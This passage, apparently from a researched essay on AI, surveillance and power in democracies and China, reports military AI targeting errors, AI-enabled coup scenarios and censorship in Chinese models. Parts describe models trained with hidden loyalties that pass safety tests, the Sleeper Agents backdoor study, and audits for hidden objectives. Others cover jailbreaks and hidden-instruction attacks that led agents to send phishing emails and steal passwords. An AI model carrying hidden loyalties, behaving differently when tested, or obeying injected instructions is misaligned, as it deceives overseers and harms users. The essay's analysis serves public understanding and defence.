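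The old entry then went into Maven, a Palantir system that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps commanders choose and manage targets. In earlier wars, staff had taken hours to draw up a list of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took minutes. The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Some officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why.

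There were also fewer people to catch the mistake. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school before the strike. The Biden administration had built up the teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, and the Pentagon undid most of that work within about four years.

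Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. On the published facts, that is a fair defence of the software but a weak defence of how people used it. A wrong database entry could have led to the same children's deaths without AI. But Maven let the military approve targets much faster, and the military used the time saved to hit more targets instead of checking them. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for reasons to reject a target, which suggests that an automated check was feasible.

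The legality of the strike is disputed. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a second strike, in Lamerd, that killed 22 people. The finding is not binding. The White House replied that the UN Human Rights Council had achieved nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

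Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March and promised to share the truth once the Pentagon had it, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. By September the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released it. The public learned what it knows from weapons analysts who identified missile fragments, commercial satellite photos of the site and officials who talked to reporters.

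### Israel's targeting software

The war in Gaza raised similar questions about Israel, another democracy. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported on a system called Lavender, citing interviews with six intelligence officers. The officers said that it scored residents of Gaza on how closely they resembled known militants and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. A check reportedly found that about 10% of its results were wrong, which would be about 3,700 of those people. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving it for attack. They also said that early in the war commanders had accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a single junior militant.

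The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders have not been able to test the system. If their account is right, commanders made the most important decisions themselves when they chose what error rate to accept, how long a check should take and how many bystanders they would kill. Even an accurate system would have led to many civilian deaths under the same rules.

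### How democracies correct abuses

Official correction has usually come years after an abuse began:

| Case | Began | Public learned of it | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census data and internment | 1942 | detention at once, the census role mostly from 2000 | apology and payments in 1988 |
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1971 | congressional committees and FISA, 1976 to 1978 |
| Bulk phone records | 2001 | mainly 2013 | court ruling and new law in 2015 |
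| Improper Section 702 searches | about 2016 | 2019 | FBI changes from 2019, new law in 2024 |
| Mobile Fortify | 2025 | 2025 | no nationwide limit by late 2026 |
| Minab strike | February 2026 | March 2026 | no published American findings by late November 2026 |

Exposure seems to have become much faster. The change may be real, since almost everyone now carries a camera and a single leaker can copy thousands of files. But the table omits any programme that began in 2025 and is still secret, so recent cases will always seem to have been exposed quickly.

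Elections can speed up the correction of misuse. Poland's government changed after the election of October 2023, and in April 2024 the new justice minister told parliament that the authorities had used Pegasus, Israeli-made spyware that takes over a phone, against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Security researchers had already found Pegasus on the phone of the man who ran the opposition's 2019 election campaign. Some of the 578 were probably legitimate suspects, but a government that had won re-election would have had little reason to publish the number.

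Authoritarian governments sometimes correct abuses too. After officials in Henan turned bank depositors' health codes red in 2022, the city of Zhengzhou punished five officials and announced that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. This took about a week, far less time than in any American case in the table. But the anger was public, the officials were local and their superiors lost nothing by punishing them. When national leaders set the policy, as in Xinjiang, no Chinese court or newspaper could challenge it, and outsiders learned about it mainly from leaks, satellite images, people who had left and software that foreign researchers reverse-engineered.

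American agencies have done nothing at home with AI that comes close in scale to the mass detention in Xinjiang. The nearest American parallel is the internment of Japanese Americans in the 1940s. The two systems differ more in whether someone outside officials' control can stop them from abusing surveillance than in whether the abuse occurs.

These checks protect foreigners much less. Section 702 targets people outside the United States by design, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that anyone abroad who uses an American email or cloud service could fall within its scope. The warrant that reformers want would protect only Americans. American courts have generally refused to judge military strikes abroad, and the families in Minab cannot vote in American elections, so they depend on American voters and journalists to care about them. A citizen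 of another country could reasonably believe that American democracy works and still not expect it to protect them.

### Signs that the checks are weakening

Evidence that the checks are failing would include officials ignoring court orders without penalty, internal watchdogs losing their staff or independence, agencies keeping too few records to audit, and people facing retaliation for exposing abuses. More surveillance alone is not evidence of failure, since a well-supervised agency might also buy a lot of AI.

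The United States shows early signs of all four. In January 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota listed 96 court orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases. The judge thought ICE had probably violated more orders that month than some federal agencies had in their entire existence. The orders mostly concerned detainees, not AI, but if courts cannot get detainees released on time, they are unlikely to be able to control how ICE uses a face-scanning app.

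Several watchdogs have also lost capacity. *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that President Trump fired all three Democratic members of the board that reviews how surveillance programmes affect privacy, and that litigation over the dismissals has left the board's status uncertain. It also says that in May 2025 the FBI closed the office that audited its Section 702 searches. The inspector general describes this as a merger into another division, which was still awaiting approval that October, and adds that the office had always been short of staff. *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (Tuccille, 2026) reports that searches concerning journalists and political and religious organisations, the kind that most need an independent auditor, rose sharply in 2025.

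The most useful records are poorly kept. Hendrix found that more than 80% of the risk-management fields in the DHS inventory appeared to be empty. Those fields should show whether anyone assessed a system's likely harm before agents used it. If the courts find that the government punished Cleland for watching ICE, that would be a worse sign than most of the others, because observers like her supplied much of the evidence about the Minnesota operation.

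Other evidence points the opposite way. Officials still leak, judges still rule against the government, and the administration published the inventory that its critics rely on. V-Dem's scores also show that the courts held up much better than Congress in 2025.

The expiry of the Section 702 approvals on 17 March 2027 will be a clear test of the checks on surveillance. If Congress has not renewed the law by then, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target. According to the Congressional Research Service, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration in June 2026 to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. If Congress declined to allow collection from American companies without individual court orders, and a president used such an order to continue it anyway, that would be stronger evidence of failing checks than any of the staff cuts.

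## Could AI concentrate power inside a democracy?

The abuses in the American record were serious, but none ended democratic government. Advanced AI could make democratic government easier to end. A small group might use AI to seize power, or citizens might keep their votes while the government gradually lost its other reasons to listen to them. If either happened in the country that led in AI, a democracy would no longer hold the lead.

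### How a small group could seize power

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some legislators climbed the fence to get in, and the parliament voted the decree down within three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

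Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar expect advanced AI to make such reluctance matter much less. In their 2025 Forethought paper, *AI-Enabled Coups*, they argue that a few people, or even one, could overthrow an established democracy once AI can do the work of the people whose help a coup now requires.

A head of government or a military commander could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to that one person. The leader could do this openly, defending each replacement as a saving or as a response to a foreign rival, and no single step would look like a coup. But once AI systems filled enough posts in the army, the police and the ministries, the leader could carry out unlawful orders without relying on people who might refuse them.

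People who build AI could do something similar in secret. The head of an AI company could have a model trained to be loyal to them personally while behaving lawfully in every test. If the armed forces then bought robots that ran on the model, the robots could turn on the government. A few units might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stood aside. If AI systems were also developing their own successors, they could pass the hidden loyalty on.

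A crude version of this kind of loyalty is already feasible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A loyalty that had to last through years of use and handle unforeseen events would be much harder to build than one triggered by a date.

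Exclusive access to the strongest models would be dangerous even without hidden loyalties. An intelligence explosion could put one project far ahead of the others within months, and its leaders or the officials supervising it might keep the best models for themselves. They could run huge numbers of copies to plan political strategy, break into computers, persuade voters and design weapons, while their opponents had only weaker models and human staff. Such a group could legally gain a lot of power before it did anything that looked like a coup.

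An unlawful order is more likely to fail when more people have to carry it out. Suppose that it fails if anyone refuses, and that each person is 95% likely to obey. With 100 people, the chance that all obey is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. With five people, it is about 77%. Real soldiers don't decide independently, because many wait to see which side is winning, so large numbers protect a democracy less than this suggests. But the basic point holds, and Amodei makes it when he worries about a drone army with too few "fingers on the button".

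Company leaders start much further from power than presidents do. Amodei observes that they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to build would be illegal or at least very suspicious. A president already lawfully commands the armed forces and would only have to get rid of the people who might refuse orders. The greater danger is therefore probably that a head of government openly replaces staff with AI, although no large army could yet function without soldiers.

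### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers to enforce rules against using their models to seize power, audit the models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for officials' use of advanced AI, supervise the leading projects, and buy the AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so that one compromised model could not control all those systems.

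Some evidence suggests that audits can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but not see its internal workings or training data, failed. An audit for secret loyalties would probably need that deeper access, which a guilty developer would have strong reason to refuse.

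Using several robot suppliers helps protect against hidden loyalties, but a president could still openly order every supplier's robots to obey the same commander. To prevent that, the robots would have to refuse unlawful orders, and someone other than the president would have to check that they did. Sharing the strongest models with more groups also gives foreign spies more chances to steal them.

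The paper argues for acting early, while nobody knows who will be in a position to carry out such a coup. This uncertainty gives even powerful people a reason to support rules that would bind their rivals. That reason weakens as the likely winners become known, and a sitting president or the head of a leading developer can already guess better than most who they will be.

### Losing influence without a coup

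Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process that requires no plotters. Voters can remove a democratic government, and it also needs citizens to work, pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. They suggest that this dependence may do even more than elections to make governments serve their people. They cite the political scientist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive partly because they needed their citizens' money and military service.

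The US government depends heavily on its workers for revenue. In fiscal 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages, provided about 84% of federal revenue. This gives the government a financial interest in a healthy, educated and employed population. If AI did most of the work, much of the revenue would come from the profits of AI companies instead, and the government would have less to gain from spending on schools.

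Automated police and soldiers would weaken mass protest, the citizens' last resort. AI that drafted and interpreted laws could make the legal system too complicated for people to use without AI of their own. Elections might continue. Politicians would still make the formal decisions, but they would increasingly rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant.

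Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would make citizens depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Legislators could instead require that people make the most important decisions, but their country would lose some of the gains from automation and might fall behind its rivals if it acted alone. A democracy that automated its government quickly to stay ahead of China could therefore leave its own citizens with less power. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major decisions AI makes and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of power.

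*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a long time, people would still be doing much of the work, and legislatures would have time to respond.

Pensioners are another reason for doubt. Most neither work nor serve in the army, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. So a group can keep much of its influence through elections alone. But governments still depend on pensioners' working children, and no democracy has yet had an electorate made up almost entirely of people it did not need.

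### The comparison with oil states

The closest existing example is the rentier state, which relies largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues use it to illustrate how a government can become less responsive when it needs its citizens less. Ross's *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015) notes that researchers have published hundreds of studies since 2001 on whether natural resources harm politics in this way. His earlier review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption.

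Haber and Menaldo disagree. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they argue that comparisons between countries can mislead, because whatever made a country authoritarian, such as weak institutions that deter other industries, may also have made it reliant on oil. They followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no resource curse. Andersen and Ross replied that the effect began only in the 1970s, when governments in many developing countries took over the oil industry from foreign companies and kept much more of the profit. They found that oil made transitions to democracy less likely after that change.

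If they are right, it matters a great deal whether the government collects AI profits directly. American AI profits go first to private companies and their shareholders, who can sue the government or fund its opponents. This gives the United States some protection against becoming a rentier state, though it also makes a few companies very powerful. A government takeover of these companies would remove much of that protection.

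The analogy is weaker in other respects. Ross's finding is about dictatorships that survive, not democracies that collapse. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered its first big oil field in 1969, and it still is. The research is therefore more relevant to China than to the United States.

The danger from AI may be greater than the experience of oil states suggests, because an oil-rich ruler still needs soldiers and clerks, even if some are foreigners, whereas AI might replace them. But AI, unlike oil, can also help citizens organise, understand the law or check what officials tell them, so the danger may instead be smaller.

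### Limits on a democracy's own use of AI

Amodei's general rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. That is the reason for his bans on mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. In a follow-up essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests several laws that could put the rule into practice:

- Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation, and a court or legal panel might control an "off switch".
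- Neither the military nor, ideally, the police could use fully autonomous weapons inside the country.
- Agencies could no longer buy the data that Americans share with private companies and analyse it in bulk.
- Anyone facing regulatory or legal action by the government would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's own.

The ban on buying data would probably be the easiest to enforce, since purchases leave contracts and invoices. The off switch would be much harder to enforce. It would protect people only if the executive could not disable it, but whoever can replace a weapon's software can usually remove a switch. A court would need its own technical staff to check that the switch still worked.

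None of these measures deals directly with propaganda. A ban on it would be hard to write, because governments have good reasons to persuade people to get vaccinated or file their taxes. Legislators would have to define when persuasion became manipulation, and an AI that had talked to someone every day for years might manipulate them without lying.

Developers can refuse some uses in their contracts, but doing so can hurt them, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* describes Anthropic's defence contract, worth up to $200 million, and the use of its model, Claude, on classified networks through partners including Palantir, which also supplies ICE. According to the article, this work does not fundamentally conflict with the limits set by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but his products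 could still help strengthen autocracy at home. Amodei himself, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very hard to restrain.

Laws against surveillance also do little if regulators cannot tell what a system does. Barez, Friend and colleagues, in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025), therefore call for research on technical protections. One of these is differential privacy, which adds random noise to an analysis so that the results reveal very little about any one person. A method *M* provides it at level ε if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's record, and any set of possible results *S*:

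P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *S*)

Under differential privacy with ε set to 0.1, adding one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. An agency that sees only the results could estimate how many people had attended a protest without learning who they were, but if it holds the original records, it can still look up a name. The law would therefore have to limit what the agency collects or have someone else hold the records. Differential privacy also makes models less accurate. For models with billions of parameters, the researchers set a goal of keeping the accuracy loss under 3%, which nobody had yet reached.

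They also want explanations with mathematical guarantees, which a court could use to confirm that a protected trait such as ethnicity had affected a decision by no more than a set amount. Officials might still disclose only the favourable parts. For citizens, the researchers propose tools that disguise faces in images or hide patterns in internet traffic. These could protect individual activists for a while, but a government can ban them or train its software to work despite them.

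Barez and colleagues accept that privacy law and independent oversight are indispensable, and that some uses of AI may need outright bans. A court stopped the Dutch government from using one of the systems they cite, SyRI, which scored people for their risk of welfare fraud. The court, in The Hague, ruled in February 2020 that SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not verify how it worked. Intelligence agencies are harder to constrain this way, and the European Union's AI Act exempts national security.

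### Is a democracy harder to capture than a one-party state?

Anyone trying to seize power in the United States would have to overcome many people who do not answer to the president. State and local officials run elections in about 10,000 jurisdictions, and the country has roughly 18,000 police agencies. Federal judges serve for life. Governors command their states' National Guard troops unless the president takes control of them. Several companies build frontier models, so a plotter who controlled one company's models would still face opponents with comparable AI. Those opponents could use it to look for hidden loyalties or defend their computers.

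China's leader does not need a coup to turn AI against opponents, because the Communist Party already controls the institutions that might object.

This is a strong reply to the idea that a company or a faction could easily take over the United States today, but it is less convincing against a president with an automated army. Coup leaders do not have to capture 10,000 election offices if they can control the capital and persuade everyone else that resistance is hopeless. Judges and governors also need people to carry out their orders. And the constitution does not guarantee competition between AI developers. The government could end that competition by merging the leading companies into one national project to beat China, or weaken it by reserving the best models for itself.

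One-party states would also lose a check on their leaders. In October 1964, Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him as Soviet leader with the support of the head of the KGB. A leader with personal control of AI security forces would have much less to fear from colleagues, so AI could shift power from a ruling party to one person.

The American and Chinese systems therefore differ mainly in their starting points, which are very far apart. In both, AI could remove a ruler's need for other people's cooperation, and an election result or a court order has no effect if nobody able to enforce it will do so. Safeguards have to be in place before machines replace the people who might refuse an order. American legislators, judges and voters can still impose those safeguards on an unwilling president, whereas nobody in China can impose them on an unwilling party leadership.

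The difference between the United States and China could still become one of kind rather than degree. If American automated weapons reliably stopped when a court ordered it, the separation of powers would survive even after machines replaced soldiers. China has no independent court that could give such an order. But if the United States automated its forces without this safeguard, its elections and courts would protect people only as long as whoever commanded the machines chose to respect them.

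## Do political systems differ in what their AI says and how safely it is built?

Political systems could shape AI models themselves as well as how governments use them. A government can decide what models may tell people about politics and whether developers must test them for dangers. One day it might also have to order a developer to stop work on a system that nobody could control.

China's political system clearly affects what Chinese models say about China. Its effect on safety is harder to judge, because Chinese developers also trail American ones in compute and capability. It is even harder to judge which government would stop a dangerous system sooner, since neither has yet faced that decision.

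### Political questions

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They chose events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, cases from Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects of Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and, for all but one model, in English. The refusal rates in Chinese were very different:

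| Model (year tested) | Developer's country | Refused to answer in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | China | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | China | 10% |
| Five GPT and Llama models (2023 and 2025) | United States | 0% to 2.8% |

Chinese and American models differed less consistently in their errors. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses lacked the key facts, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range at about 8%. One Chinese model wrongly described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

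Weaker technology or different customers could explain some of the gap in refusals, but probably not most of it. The gap was much smaller on 30 topics that people in China can discuss fairly openly. Most models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but language mattered less than the developer's country. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect. But Pan and Xu do not say that regulation caused the difference, because the two groups of models differ in many other ways.

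Changing one detail of a request at a time gives better evidence of what causes a model to refuse it. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the cities and the name of the government so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse the version about China. They also refused requests that involved organising people more often than requests that merely criticised the government, even if the organisers supported the government.

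This closely resembles how China censors social media. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much harsh criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together. The models are cruder than those censors because they also refused some plain criticism, even though they could tell criticism from organising when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests.

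The same experiment gives a reason not to rank countries by overall refusal rates. On a separate set of harmful requests, the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other ones. But the comparison covered only eight models. Randomly assigning the labels "Chinese" and "American" to those models would produce a difference at least this large about 24% of the time, and the difference disappeared when the researchers left out two permissive American models.

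Counting refusals also misses answers that repeat the official line. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. That December, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English.

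Switching to English does not always produce freer answers. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts and found almost the same refusals and official phrases in Chinese, English, French and Japanese. The disagreement between studies may be partly due to the products tested, since a company can add filters to its chatbot that a downloaded model lacks.

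### How political rules reach a model

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A service that could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before opening to the public. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

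In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical thresholds for these principles. Developers must reject any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful, including political offences. They must keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They must also keep at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. A model that avoided politics would therefore fail, which may be one reason Chinese models often give an official answer instead of refusing.

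Political control can affect a model's output through its training data, its fine-tuning or filters around the finished product. Control through training data affects American models too. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, matched text from Chinese state-coordinated media. These made up 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese documents, but up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

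To test whether such text changes a model, researchers gave Meta's open-weight Llama-2-13b extra training on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model's answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original's in almost 80% of comparisons. Commercial models behave consistently with this result. In blind comparisons, human raters found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the English one 75.3% of the time. An American company's model can therefore absorb some of the effects of Chinese censorship simply through training on Chinese text, though Fortune (2026) points out that this does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models.

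Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the answers a developer wants, can suppress a model's knowledge without removing it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that GLM-Z1, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, answered 32 sensitive questions accurately and in detail in English, but in Chinese refused those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, censorship and Hong Kong. Alibaba's Qwen instead used the Chinese Communist Party's framing in 94% of its Chinese answers to the same questions.

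DeepSeek's answers became more evasive over successive versions. China Media Project (2025) found that DeepSeek's December 2024 V3 model gave complete answers to 52% of sensitive questions in Chinese, while the first version of R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, did so for 30%. A later version of R1 gave more stock replies that resembled party statements.

Filters are separate programs that block a question or an answer. Alibaba's service, for example, rejected some of Liu and colleagues' requests with an error message from a content check. Researchers disagree about how much of DeepSeek's censorship comes from such filters. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers about China differed from those of a group of mostly Western models, but answers from a copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud did not. Neither version stood out on American politics.

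Other evidence suggests that much of the censorship is in the model itself. CAISI ran the published weights on its own machines and still found the party's narratives, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models distilled from R1 inherited its censorship.

Where the censorship happens matters outside China because a company's filter applies only to its own service, while anyone who downloads the model also gets any censorship trained into it. A foreign firm that builds a product on a Chinese model could pass on that censorship without noticing. DeepSeek once refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

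### Political bias in American models

American models also have political leanings, but these vary from company to company. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then asked each model in a new conversation how favourable its description had been. Chinese models prompted in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably than American models prompted in English did, and described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists less favourably.

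Among American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's. Alibaba seeks international customers, while Baidu's model is aimed at the Chinese market. The tests date from late 2024, and newer models may give different results.

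The US government has also tried to influence what models say. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should not favour. Suppliers can meet part of the requirement by disclosing the instructions and evaluations behind a model. A supplier that breaks the terms may have to pay for shutting the model down.

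This order is far narrower than the Chinese rules. A company can sell a model that fails the test to anyone except the federal government, and it can criticise the order or challenge it in court. But developers usually build one main model for all their customers, so a condition on government contracts could affect the version that everyone uses. Buyl and colleagues warn that neutrality is too poorly defined to enforce safely and that rules requiring it are open to political abuse. They would rather see regulators require openness about design choices and prevent a few models from dominating. That advice is harder to follow in China, where the government sets the acceptable answers.

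American companies sometimes make their AI avoid politics without any government order. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the public version of Gemini refused more questions about political figures than most other models, apparently because of Google's safety filters. Gemini refused at similar rates across languages, whereas two Russian models refused especially often in Russian. Caution that applies equally to all politicians is irritating, but it is much less useful to a ruler than selective caution.

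When the subject is not China, a developer's country poorly predicts how its model behaves. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models by asking them to write social media posts that promoted harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed outlets. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided spreading the claim at full strength in 91% of its responses, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in about 56%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in about 38%. The worst performer, at 9.3%, was a model from Mistral, a company in democratic France.

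When Quelle and colleagues instead used factually grounded claims that were critical of China, all but one of the Chinese developers' models complied far less often, by 55 to 78 percentage points, than they did with comparable harmless claims. The exception, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, suggests that Chinese companies still have some room to choose how strictly they censor.

Models do not divide by political system on foreign policy either. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan presented models with more than 400 international crises. DeepSeek favoured escalation about as much as Google's Gemini, a small Llama model and an older Qwen model, and more than GPT-4o.

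### Safety testing and safeguards

Anthropic argues that Chinese developers are well behind American ones on safety. Its May 2026 paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. A company may run tests without publishing the results, so the figure reflects how open developers are more than how careful they are. Openness still matters because outsiders cannot check unpublished tests.

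Anthropic cites CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, which found that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested models as agents that carry out tasks, hiding malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

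CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The gap is too wide to dismiss as salesmanship, but the results cover only one Chinese company's models at one point in time.

A newer Chinese model did considerably better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model, released that June, refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. But it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. It also never refused to develop working software exploits when CAISI asked without stating a malicious purpose.

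SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, got a worse result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. The two results are compatible if GLM-5.2's safeguards react mainly to openly malicious wording. Constant refusal also causes problems, because people who defend computers need help with many of the same tasks as attackers. Z.ai published no safeguard results for the model, so the lack of openness has continued past 2025.

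Models behind the frontier can now be dangerous too. In July 2026 the British and American institutes had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. NIST reports that it completed the attack in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The strongest American models succeeded in six or seven of ten. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. But Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within days, and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards.

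Some people suspect that censorship itself makes a model less safe, because training a model to give false accounts of history might teach it to deceive people about other things. The worry is reasonable, but there is no good evidence so far that Chinese models are unusually skilled at deception.

Chinese institutions do work on these dangers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It covers dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, and sets "yellow lines" that should prompt extra safeguards and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested leading Chinese and foreign models and concluded that none had crossed a red line.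 This work resembles what the large American developers do, but the framework doesn't bind the companies that build most of China's models.

### Would a one-party state stop a dangerous system sooner?

Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, is one source of the argument that the Communist Party's fear of losing power would make it stop an uncontrollable AI system. He said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the party would put officials in government agencies and companies to watch for the danger. If he is right, people who think the party is obsessed with power have the most reason to trust it to stop such a system.

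The party can stop a company. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. The party would also meet little organised resistance, because its leaders have consistently refused to allow independent organising, as Bequelin (2026) notes in *Shooting the Suns*. Unlike an American company, a Chinese AI company could not delay a shutdown order by suing the government.

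China already requires state approval before many AI services open to the public. The regulator uses this approval mainly to control content, but it could add tests for dangerous capabilities to the same process. But the 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, so a system that improved itself inside a laboratory could become dangerous before anyone applied for approval.

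The main objection is that a ruler can only act on a danger that someone reports. The Soviet leadership was at least as concerned with control as China's is, but that did not prevent the Chernobyl disaster. In 1983, tests on a reactor of the same type in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly raise its power. The designers knew about the flaw but did not correct it, and the staff at Chernobyl did not understand how dangerous it was. On 26 April 1986 the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button and the reactor exploded. The authorities took about a day and a half to evacuate the nearest city, and told the public only on 28 April, after Sweden had detected the radiation.

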